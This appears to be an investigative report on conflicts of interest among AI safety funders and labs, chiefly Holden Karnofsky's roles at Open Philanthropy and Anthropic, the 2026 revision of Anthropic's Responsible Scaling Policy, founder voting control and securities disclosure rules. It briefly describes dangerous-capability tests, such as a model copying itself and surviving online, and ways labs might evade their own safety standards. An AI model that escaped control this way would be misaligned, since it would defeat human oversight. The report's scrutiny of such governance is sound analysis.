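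The list is detailed. It records that a staff member rented an apartment from a board member of a grantee, and that the co-founder of another charity had stayed several times at a house Karnofsky shared. It also includes a marriage similar to Mara's. GiveWell recommended three grants to the charity One for the World while the husband of a GiveWell fundraiser chaired the charity's advisory board and executive committee. She had joined GiveWell before the second and third grants. The entry does not record whether she had any say in those grants, although her job was raising money, not assessing charities.

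Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board, and the heads of two charities that GiveWell funds are trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. According to GiveWell, she recuses herself from any board decision about those two people or their organisations. Her conflict comes from the positions she holds rather than a family tie, but GiveWell names the person, the conflict and the decisions she stays out of. Open Philanthropy's readers have not had a statement of this kind.

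Even this list omits the best-known marriage in the field, between Amodei and GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky. This may be because the list pairs board members with staff, and Karnofsky had left the staff in 2017. GiveWell could still have included the marriage under its catch-all category for other relationships worth disclosing.

GiveWell also uses internal disclosure. Its *Personal Relationship Guidance* asks both people in a relationship to notify the chief executive and a senior human resources official. So public and internal disclosure can work together, at least where grants go mostly to health charities and staff are less likely to be married to applicants.

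### Which rules an outsider can verify

| Policy | If a spouse runs the applicant organisation | Does the public learn of the marriage? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, before August 2017 | No published rule on recusal | Often, in the grant write-up | The tie, but seldom how staff handled it |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 summary | The legal team chooses among three remedies | Generally not | The wording of the policy |
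| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | The same three remedies | The policy makes no such promise | The wording of the policy |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 draft | Recusal | Generally not | The wording, and lesser ties once the fund makes a grant |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 working version | Recusal by default, with exceptions | Only if the manager chooses | The wording of the policy |
| GiveWell's public list | The list sets no rule | Yes, if GiveWell lists it | The tie, and sometimes a stated recusal |

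A firm rule is easier to test than a flexible one. If leaked Long-Term Future Fund votes showed a manager backing a current partner's application, they would establish that the manager had broken the 2020 draft's rule. Under Open Philanthropy's procedure, an investigator could stay on a spouse's application and still comply, provided the legal team had chosen one of the milder remedies. Outsiders also don't know whose relationships to ask about when a grant page omits the investigator's name, as the OpenAI page does.

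GiveWell's claims are the easiest to check. GiveWell (2026) published the minutes of its October 2025 board meeting, although it redacted some attachments. If the minutes record who left the room, a reader could compare them with Amodei's stated recusal.

A funder could do more than Open Philanthropy has done and still not name couples. One commenter proposed that grantmakers confirm, when asked privately, whether a given employee is recused from decisions on a given applicant, without explaining why. That would reveal a little about the employee, but far less than a notice on a website. A funder could also publish how many grants each year raised a material conflict and how many led to recusal. This would protect nearly everyone's privacy and show whether recusal, the strongest remedy, is ever used. None of these policies provides for publishing such figures.

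## Holden Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy while his wife led Anthropic

For about two years after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic, her husband, Holden Karnofsky, oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on the risks of advanced AI. He went on leave in March 2023, gave up the title of co-chief executive that July and left the staff on 29 April 2024. By early 2023 he was disclosing the marriage and his wife's shares in his writing. There is no known statement that he recused himself from any grant decision because of the marriage or the shares.

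### His power over AI grants

Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's only chief executive until mid-2021, when Alexander Berger became co-chief executive. They divided the work by cause, as Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and the effort to draw more people into work on the long-run future. Both reported to the board, so nobody on the staff ranked above Karnofsky on an AI grant.

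The division followed what each man already did, but it left the AI grants with Karnofsky, the chief executive who was married to the president of an AI company. It also made Berger his equal rather than a subordinate, so Berger would have been a good substitute on any grant involving Anthropic. Karnofsky's announcement mentions neither the marriage nor such an arrangement.

Open Philanthropy formally only recommends grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna decide what happens to their money, but in practice its staff had a good deal of freedom. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the two donors had become more involved and would now have a say in some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. Karnofsky was in charge of AI grants mostly before this change. He also had a say in the size of the AI budget. Commenting on Karnofsky's 2023 post *Taking a leave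 of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Moskovitz wrote that the balance between long-run causes and the rest was one of the few decisions that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always made together. Moskovitz also agreed with another reader that Karnofsky had had "a lot of leverage on AI safety".

The donors knew about the marriage, so they could allow for it when they weighed Karnofsky's advice on AI. When he left in 2024, Moskovitz thanked Daniela Amodei for luring him to San Francisco for their first meeting, some fourteen years earlier. Open Philanthropy did not help the applicants Karnofsky turned down take the marriage into account.

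Karnofsky's leave began on 8 March 2023, and Berger ran the organisation alone, as he had during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021. Karnofsky said he feared that AI powerful enough to transform society might arrive within the decade and wanted to work on the problem directly. He also said he had always preferred building several organisations to running one indefinitely. The four leaders had been discussing how Open Philanthropy could run without him since 2018, before Anthropic existed. The marriage is therefore unlikely to have been his only reason for leaving the top job, and his announcement did not mention it.

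In July 2023 Berger permanently became sole chief executive and Karnofsky returned as Director of AI Strategy. Karnofsky's announcement, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023), does not say whether the new post carried authority over grants. It names Emily Oehlsen as head of the global health side but no counterpart for AI and other catastrophic risks. In February 2024 Berger appointed Howie Lempel, a former employee, to that role on an interim basis, according to Berger's post *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*. It is unclear who besides Berger had the final say on AI grants during the seven months in between.

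Outsiders were understandably confused. In October 2023, one reader told Karnofsky that he had "a huge amount of clout" over hundreds of millions of dollars in AI safety funding and should use it more boldly.

| Period | Post | Power over AI grants | Limits announced because of the marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2021 | Sole chief executive | Oversaw all grantmaking | None found |
| Mid-2021 to March 2023 | Co-chief executive | Oversaw AI grants, with no superior on the staff | None found |
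| March to July 2023 | Co-chief executive, on leave | Berger ran the organisation | Possible limits on his safety standards work only |
| July 2023 to April 2024 | Director of AI Strategy | Not significant, by his later account | None found |
| From 29 April 2024 | Visiting scholar at Carnegie; member of Open Philanthropy's board | None at Carnegie; a director's oversight at Open Philanthropy | None found |

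### What he disclosed about his wife's shares

The fullest account of the couple's finances came in response to readers' questions. Under the announcement of Karnofsky's leave, a commenter called Ofer noted that Karnofsky had recently disclosed on his blog, Cold Takes, that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ofer pointed out that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most relationship disclosures under Karnofsky's leadership, and asked how Karnofsky planned to handle future conflicts of interest. Another reader asked what share of the equity Karnofsky's wife had legally pledged to charity.

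Karnofsky answered on 22 March 2023 that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding. She had pledged none of her OpenAI equity, he said, but might pledge more if a "tangible compelling reason" arose. He added that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict when he wasn't sure the other person knew of it.

That habit, if he kept to it, is better than a notice on a website because it informs people before he tries to persuade them. The only evidence for it is his own word, though anyone who met him could contradict it.

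The pledge reduces the financial conflict of interest by less than the figure of 80% suggests. The household would keep less money, but a donor who cares about her causes still wants the shares to rise so that those causes receive more. Owning equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI weakens any financial motive to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but strengthens the motive to oppose measures that would hurt both.

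In June 2023 Karnofsky described his wife's equity in both companies as "significant". In an online exchange that seems to concern this disclosure, a reader asked how much of Anthropic his wife and brother-in-law owned, and wrote that the prospect of billions would certainly sway the reader's own opinions. A moderator warned the reader for sarcasm, which other users thought unfair. Karnofsky wrote that he did not plan to disclose the exact amount and that readers did not need it to judge what he said. He did not deny that the conflict affected his views, but he objected to people inferring his position on a particular question from his marriage, because they had been wrong more than once.

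He has a point about the amount. Mathews and Goldman report that investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025. If Daniela Amodei had owned 1% of it (an invented figure), her stake would have been worth $600 million, or $120 million after giving away 80%. Learning that her true share was half or double that would hardly change how much a reader trusts Karnofsky. The exact figure matters more for comparing him with other people in the debate, as one of his critics later tried to do.

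### No recusal on the record

Neither Karnofsky's posts nor Open Philanthropy's announcements from 2021 to 2024 contain a statement that he recused himself from decisions about Anthropic or the organisations that test its models. Such a statement may exist elsewhere, and an internal recusal would have left no public record. Under the written policy that Open Philanthropy later summarised, its legal team could also have chosen a milder remedy than recusal.

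The nearest thing to a limit stated at the time was in Karnofsky's March 2023 reply, and it covered his work on safety standards, not grants. He wrote that he might be restricted to advising on the standards, with no formal powers, and might even decide he could not work in that area at all. He said that for the moment he was only exploring options and giving informal advice.

In April 2024, Karnofsky said he had stopped being significantly involved in grantmaking. This was a change of job that applied to all applicants alike, and "significantly" leaves room for some involvement. He did not claim to have recused himself during the two years when he was plainly responsible for AI grants, and there is no account of whether he made careful private arrangements in that period.

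According to Loeber, Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021 because of his wife's role at Anthropic, but he stayed in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants for another year and a half. The two positions arguably called for different treatment, since a funder owes Anthropic's rivals nothing like a director's duty of loyalty. But a funder can still affect Anthropic by choosing whether to fund tests that embarrass it or campaigns that would restrict it.

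A complete recusal would have been hard to define. Grants to an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models clearly bear on the company, as do grants to a think tank that drafts rules for AI labs or to campaigners who want AI development to stop. A scholarship for young researchers has a weaker connection, since some of them may go to work there. If Karnofsky had recused himself from all of these, he would have had little of the AI programme left to run. A narrower rule, under which Berger decided on grants to evaluators and to groups that lobby about lab regulation, would have been workable from mid-2021.

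If Karnofsky recused himself, the colleagues who took over might have had their own connections to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board for part of this period. He later resigned because the seat conflicted with his policy work for the funder. When Anthropic named the first five trustees of the body that helps choose its directors, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* was surprised to see "the Open Philanthropy network" in all the powerful roles, and reminded readers of Karnofsky's marriage. One of those trustees, Zach Robinson, had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff until early 2023. These connections don't show that the marriage influenced an appointment, but they do mean that Karnofsky's recusal would have separated the funder from the lab less than an outsider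 might expect.

### Safety standards that Anthropic adopted

Karnofsky took leave to explore direct work on AI safety, beginning with the standards that ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, and others were developing for AI labs. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) sketches how such standards might spread. Someone would first write a rough, voluntary standard. A lab would test, for instance, whether a model seemed able to copy itself and survive on the internet without human help. If so, the lab would not release the model or build a much larger one until it could give strong assurances that the model was secure and would behave as intended. Once several top labs had signed up, the others would look odd for refusing, and governments might eventually copy the standard into law. Karnofsky conceded that a lab could "weasel out" by, for example, choosing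 a lenient auditor, but he thought even a standard with such loopholes would make labs more careful.

In September 2023, ARC Evals published its version of the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A lab that adopts such a policy states in advance which dangerous capabilities it could not handle safely with its current safeguards, how it will test for them, what it will do if a model has them, including pausing development, and how outsiders can check that it is keeping its word. ARC Evals allowed a lab to continue past its own limit if rivals' work posed an unacceptable danger and the lab had exhausted other ways of preventing that danger, provided it told its staff, its board and governments openly that its work was no longer safe.

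The page credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and a colleague, Chris Painter, with help on framing and language. Anthropic adopted its own Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals and wrote that the evaluator's framework had "inspired our approach". Other labs later adopted similar policies.

While he was on Open Philanthropy's payroll, Karnofsky helped an evaluator describe a set of rules that his wife's company then adopted. Judging by the credits, he contributed more to the wording than to the substance. He played a larger part in promoting the idea. In October 2023 he wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get such policies adopted.

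Karnofsky's disclosures about this work were uneven. In the June *Playbook*, he put a conflict-of-interest notice at the start of the part about successful, careful AI labs. The earlier part about standards has no notice, although Anthropic was an obvious candidate to adopt the standards. The ARC Evals page thanks him without mentioning his wife, an omission for which ARC Evals was at least as responsible as he was. He made a proper disclosure in October at the start of *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay on pauses and scaling policies, stating that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

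Ofer had raised the main objection to this work before it began, arguing that AI companies can easily end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and so keep governments away, and that a conflict of interest can push an adviser towards it through self-deception. Karnofsky replied that much of the advice on standards would come from lab employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, and that nobody could exclude them all from the discussion.

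That is true, but listeners already discount what a company's employee says about rules for the company. Karnofsky came from a philanthropic funder, and listeners who didn't know about his marriage would have thought him neutral. Disclosing the conflict at the start of meetings, as he did, therefore mattered more than it would have for an Anthropic employee, and so did the missing notices. As for Ofer's worry itself, Karnofsky wrote in October that scaling policies alone were not enough, and that government rules would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies impose on themselves.

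### Leaving for the Carnegie Endowment

Karnofsky named the marriage as a reason for leaving Open Philanthropy only when he left its staff altogether. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about this was a significant problem, given his past role. He also wanted to get away from the "particular power dynamics" of philanthropy. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions, especially since he was "married to the President of a major AI company".

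Berger published his own announcement, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024), the same day. It pays warm tribute to his co-founder but does not mention the marriage. Throughout this period, Karnofsky disclosed the tie in posts under his own name, but Open Philanthropy's announcements of his changes of role, including those he wrote for it, did not mention it. The Carnegie Endowment's biography of him, however, states that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both labs through her.

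Karnofsky's departure left some ambiguity because he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being". Directors do not usually pick grants, but this board had appointed Berger and oversaw him. Two weeks later, Karnofsky told readers that his new role at Carnegie would give him no authority over grants, but he did not say whether, as an Open Philanthropy director, he would stay out of discussions about AI.

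### The shares and a pause in AI development

Adam Scholl, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, thought the move to Carnegie made the conflict worse. Karnofsky would study which AI capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe, how to spot them early and what safeguards they needed, and governments might act on what he wrote. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development were paused, though nobody outside the family can check this without knowing the size of the stake. He asked whether Karnofsky was doing anything about it, such as converting the equity to cash.

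Karnofsky replied that his wife was not planning to sell all of her equity, and gave three reasons:

- The decision was hers to make.
- The equity carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of it could affect how the company was governed.
- A sale would make little difference to his conflict, real or perceived, because the husband of a company's president cannot claim to be impartial about it whether or not she owns shares.

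The first reason is fair but incomplete, since he alone decided which jobs to take while she held the shares. The second is plausible for a founder's stake in Anthropic but much less convincing for equity in OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled the company. The third is candid and right about loyalty, but it understates the financial incentive. A pause would threaten a fortune held in shares far more than one held in cash, and Scholl had asked about that danger.

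Karnofsky acknowledged that he had a significant conflict of interest that was not going away, and left readers to decide how much to discount his arguments. In his defence, he pointed out that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if the choice were his. He also said he believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity if it affected it at all.

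The first claim is accurate. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current course, the risk of a world run by AI systems with the wrong goals, or something about as bad, was between 10% and 90%. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global halt, backed by regulation, to general improvements in AI capabilities, production of the most useful chips and important advances in algorithms, and that it might last for decades. A shareholder trying to protect an investment would be unlikely to publish those views.

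But he was describing a hypothetical world. He recommended scaling policies for the real one, as a compromise that people who doubted the danger could also accept. One reader found the first half of the essay very close to their own views, and wondered how much Karnofsky's conflict of interest explained his preference for scaling policies over a pause now.

The claim about the equity depends on what the policy is compared with. A policy that may one day force Anthropic to stop is worse for its shareholders than no rules at all, but much better for them than an immediate halt, because the company can keep building and selling models until a test shows that one is dangerous. Karnofsky's *Playbook* also predicted that labs that refused to adopt standards would tend to have worse reputations and more trouble attracting staff and customers. If so, a lab that adopted standards early, as Anthropic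 did, could gain on its rivals.

He did consider the alternative that would have hurt the shares most, a US government moratorium on training models beyond roughly the then-current scale. He thought it would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, if the public broadly supported it. He had very low confidence in that judgment and hadn't decided whether he should campaign for any particular policy. Someone with no stake in either company could have reached the same position. In the discussion of his move to Carnegie, he explained that he often focused on companies because he expected them to act faster than governments.

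## The Amodei siblings and Karnofsky inside Anthropic

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. He updated his LinkedIn profile, and a company spokesperson confirmed the job to Fortune in February. Mathews and Goldman give his title as "member of technical staff", which doesn't indicate seniority because AI labs use it for many of their researchers and engineers. He reports to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, and works mainly on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

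Karnofsky was the president's husband and the chief executive's brother-in-law, and his job was to work on the rules under which Anthropic might have to hold back a product. Although companies seldom announce individual hires, Anthropic could easily have published a short notice naming his manager.

Karnofsky had already been advising Anthropic for some months. He later wrote that he began spending a lot of time on its safety policy about a year after the company adopted it, which would be the autumn of 2024. If he was still on Open Philanthropy's board then, he was helping to oversee a funder of AI safety work while advising his wife's company on its safety rules. It is unclear whether Anthropic paid him for the advice.

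### A manager outside the family

Because Kaplan manages him, neither Karnofsky's wife nor his brother-in-law has to judge his work or decide what he does next. Kaplan can also reject a draft without causing a family conflict. He is better placed to do so than most managers would be, because he is a founder and the Amodeis could not easily push him aside for being hard on a relative.

But Kaplan presumably reports to Dario Amodei, so the person who decides still answers to someone with a conflict of interest, as happens when the head of a foundation steps aside. Staff below Kaplan have less protection than he does. An engineer who thinks Karnofsky's plan is wrong has to criticise the president's husband, which is uncomfortable whatever the reporting line. The reporting line also doesn't affect what a couple discuss at home or what their shares are worth.

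Joining Anthropic made Karnofsky's conflict of interest easier for outsiders to handle in one respect, because listeners can no longer mistake him for a neutral party, as they could while he worked for a funder. Many of his colleagues presumably own shares in the company too, but his marriage gives him a far larger stake than an ordinary employee's and a personal tie to its two top leaders.

The policy gives those two people a part in the decisions. Anthropic now writes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment and the plans are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors, must also approve a report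 if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

| Who approves a Risk Report | When | Tie to Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (Dario Amodei) | Always | Brother-in-law |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Always | His manager, by his own account |
| Board of directors | When the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | His wife chairs it and his brother-in-law is a member |
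| Long-Term Benefit Trust | When the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | No known family tie |

Karnofsky has described himself as an adviser reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so Kaplan presumably held that post at the time. In ordinary cases, then, the two people who apply the policy are Karnofsky's brother-in-law and his manager. The trust is the approver furthest from the family, but the policy requires its consent only in the special case. Anthropic could reduce the problem by sending every report to the trust.

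### Dropping the commitment to pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Karnofsky led the work on the new version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI. He has written that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began soon after joining the company.

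The new version divides the old requirements into two groups. Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, including those against using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It now presents more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, as recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals.

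Karnofsky mainly argues that one careful company achieves little by stopping while others continue. He also thought Anthropic could not meet the stricter security requirements in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years.

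The old rules also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. The evidence was often too weak to prove them wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer show that a certain risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that if a company stopped work because of evidence like that, the public would probably see it as raising a false alarm.

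The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding. One reader, commenting online on Karnofsky's defence, said people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The first version of the policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

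*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on whether Anthropic broke its promises, notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. But in 2023 he had helped the evaluator METR develop and promote the idea behind those promises.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep.

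Their view shows that people outside the company could find Karnofsky's case persuasive. His position also had a precedent in METR's 2023 proposal, which let a lab continue if its rivals were dangerous enough. I see no good reason to think his marriage led him to this opinion.

Even so, few decisions at work could have been more closely tied to his household's finances. The commitment set out when Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models, and so give up revenue. In 2024 Karnofsky defended himself by saying that what he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of his wife's shares. That defence is much harder to make for the 2026 revision. The effect on the share price might be small, because investors may never have taken the old commitment seriously and candid Risk Reports could embarrass the company, but shareholders would generally prefer that Anthropic not be bound by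 such a promise.

### What he disclosed when he defended the change

Karnofsky published a long defence of the new policy on the day it came out. He wrote that he took significant responsibility for the change and favoured nearly everything about it. The defence opens with a note that the views are his own, not Anthropic's. Unlike the note on his October 2023 essay about scaling policies, this one does not mention his marriage.

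Readers needed the notice less in 2026, because an Anthropic employee defending an Anthropic policy is obviously not neutral. But without it, they would have discounted Karnofsky's views only as much as any employee's, even though his household had a founder's stake. He could have copied a suitable sentence he had already written. One commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the weakened policy without raising the financial conflicts of Dario Amodei and Karnofsky.

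### The siblings' votes

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. They and five other founders are the members of a company that will hold a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of some directors, so the founders together can outvote all other shareholders on those matters.

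The trust elects the other directors, who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning they have no money at stake in the company. The family therefore does not control the board by itself, and the siblings alone cannot control the special share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) names the other five members as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah and Kaplan, who is Karnofsky's manager.

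How much the family tie adds to the Amodeis' influence depends on how the seven founders reach decisions. Suppose, as an invented and simplified rule, that each has one vote and four votes win. If the others vote at random, a founder acting alone is on the winning side about 66% of the time. Two siblings who always vote together need only two of the other five votes, and they win about 81% of the time. Any two founders who always voted together would have the same advantage, and siblings can fall out. Still, the other founders have reason to expect the Amodeis to agree more often than most pairs.

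Each founder may also name a ranked list of successors. The list is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a founder has chosen a relative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue over the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case.

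Being "financially disinterested" also rules out only financial ties. The trustees are supposed to check the founders, but one founder, Daniela Amodei, is linked to two of the trustees through her seat on GiveWell's board.

### How large the stake has become

In 2023, Karnofsky declined to say how much of Anthropic his family owned. Each founder reportedly owns about 2% of the company, according to *Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth* (Dina, 2026). Canelakes (2026), in the headline of *Voluntary, revocable*, values the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. If the seven founders own equal amounts, each holds about $20 billion and would keep about $4 billion. The founders can withdraw the promise, as the title suggests.

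The new share structure also weakens one reason Karnofsky gave for his wife not selling her shares, that they carried important voting rights. After the listing, the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes no matter how few ordinary shares they own, and it has no economic value of its own. Daniela Amodei could therefore give away her ordinary shares and keep her say over the special share.

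The family can give away some shares without losing the votes attached to them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists two irrevocable agreements that let the chief executive vote shares belonging to charities.

### What US securities rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies that sell shares to the American public to disclose certain facts about their leaders' relatives. Two items in its disclosure rules, Regulation S-K, apply here.

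Item 401(d) requires the company to disclose any family relationship among its directors and executive officers, including people it has chosen for those posts. This covers relationships by blood, marriage or adoption, as distant as first cousins. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and executives, so Anthropic has to disclose that they are brother and sister. Karnofsky falls outside this item unless he is an executive officer, and his title does not suggest that he is.

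Item 404, which applies further down the organisation, requires a company to disclose any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, and their spouses, siblings, in-laws and other immediate family. This is a much wider group than MIT's definition covers. Karnofsky is a related person both as Daniela's husband and as Dario's brother-in-law.

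A job counts as a transaction, and technical staff at frontier labs generally earn well over $120,000, especially once shares are included, so Anthropic almost certainly has to report Karnofsky's employment. A company going public must also report such transactions from the two financial years before its most recent one. A filing in late 2026 would therefore cover his hiring in January 2025 and any paid advice he gave in 2024.

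The company must name the related person, explain the relationship and give the approximate value of the transaction. It must also describe its procedure for approving such transactions and identify any that bypassed it. This report has not established what Anthropic says about Karnofsky in its own passages on family relationships and related-party transactions.

Disclosure under these rules would answer some questions that Open Philanthropy's critics could not. The company would have to disclose the relationship publicly, with a dollar figure, even if the couple would prefer privacy. But the rules were written for investors who worry that executives are enriching their relatives. Anthropic could comply fully by reporting Karnofsky's pay, without mentioning that he led the revision of its main safety policy. Neither item requires anyone to step aside from a decision.

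Anthropic will also be a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it plans to list, because its founders hold more than half the votes. Controlled companies don't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on pay and nominations. They still need an independent audit committee, and that committee or another independent group of directors must review transactions with related persons. Someone outside the family should therefore have to review Karnofsky's employment, though they would review the terms of his job and not the quality of his advice on safety.

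### Daniela Amodei's remarks about effective altruism

In March 2025, two months after her husband joined Anthropic, Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Members of the movement objected online that Anthropic was not being candid about its connections to them.

The critics had good reason to call the answer incomplete. Her husband co-founded two of the movement's best-known institutions, and she sits on the board of one of them, GiveWell. Her answer alone gave a poor idea of how close she was to the movement. This matters because Anthropic asks the public to trust its statements on much more serious subjects.

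In her defense, Daniela Amodei was giving her own view of the effective altruism label. People can support charities that effective altruists recommend without joining the movement, and many who once used the name dropped it after the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. She is also not answerable for the affiliations of her husband, Holden Karnofsky. Wired mentioned his role in the same article, so readers had that context.

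I think her answer was evasive about Anthropic's history but not false about herself. The marriage is the weakest part of the case against her, because Karnofsky's objection to people inferring his opinions from his marriage applies equally to inferring hers. Her seat on GiveWell's board is better evidence, because she chose to accept it.

### His standing at Coefficient Giving

Karnofsky left the staff of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in April 2024 but stayed on its board "at least for the time being". Secondary accounts disagree about what happened next, so it is unclear whether he still has a role there. Only the funder's own current list of directors could confirm either account.

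Whether he is still a director affects how independent the funder looks. If he has left, his remaining ties are that he was once its chief executive and may still have friends there. If he is still a director, an Anthropic employee married to the company's president helps oversee a body that pays for outside scrutiny of AI labs and may soon receive a great deal of money from Anthropic's staff.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 conflict-of-interest policy would not clearly cover that situation. Its disclosure requirement may not apply to a director who only supervises the chief executive. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards but has no similar guidance for lab employees who sit on Coefficient Giving's own board.

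## Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra across a funder, two testers and OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra are married, and between them have held posts at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, METR and the US government's AI testing centre. Since September 2026, he has helped oversee safety at OpenAI while she has worked for METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models.

The best public evidence of the marriage is Piper's 2023 article in Asterisk. Earlier, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described Christiano as Cotra's fiancé and the head of an AI alignment nonprofit. That nonprofit is ARC, which Christiano founded in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. So the couple were engaged at some point between 2021 and 2023, quite possibly before Open Philanthropy made its two grants to ARC in 2022.

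### Ten years of posts

| Date | Christiano | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Not yet at OpenAI | Joins Open Philanthropy as a research analyst |
| 2017–2021 | Leads alignment research at OpenAI; technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, working on AI from 2018 |
| 2021 | Founds ARC | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | ARC receives two Open Philanthropy grants | Open Philanthropy, in AI research and strategy |
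| 2023 | Runs ARC; one of Anthropic's first five trustees | Open Philanthropy |
| Dates unclear | Adviser to METR and member of its board | – |
| 2024 | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from about April | Leads Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking; on Redwood Research's board |
| 2025 | Government institute, renamed CAISI that year | Senior adviser on AI at Open Philanthropy |
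| By August 2026 | Senior technical adviser at CAISI | Technical staff at METR |
| September 2026 | Joins the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee; remains at CAISI with recusals | METR |

The couple's work overlapped before ARC existed. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to estimate when AI would reach human level, and Christiano, then at OpenAI, helped her. In her 169-page report, she estimated a 10% chance of "transformative" AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander thought the report would probably affect millions of dollars in funding. A forecast that powerful AI is coming soon makes grants for AI safety look more urgent, which benefits people who do that work, as Christiano did. But Cotra explained her reasoning in detail, so readers could check it for bias in a way they can't check a grant decision.

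### The 2022 grants to ARC

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 for general support. A second grant, of $1.25 million over two years, followed in November, according to *Alignment Research Center*, a notice from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Each announcement describes ARC's research in about a sentence, and neither names the grant investigator or mentions a recusal.

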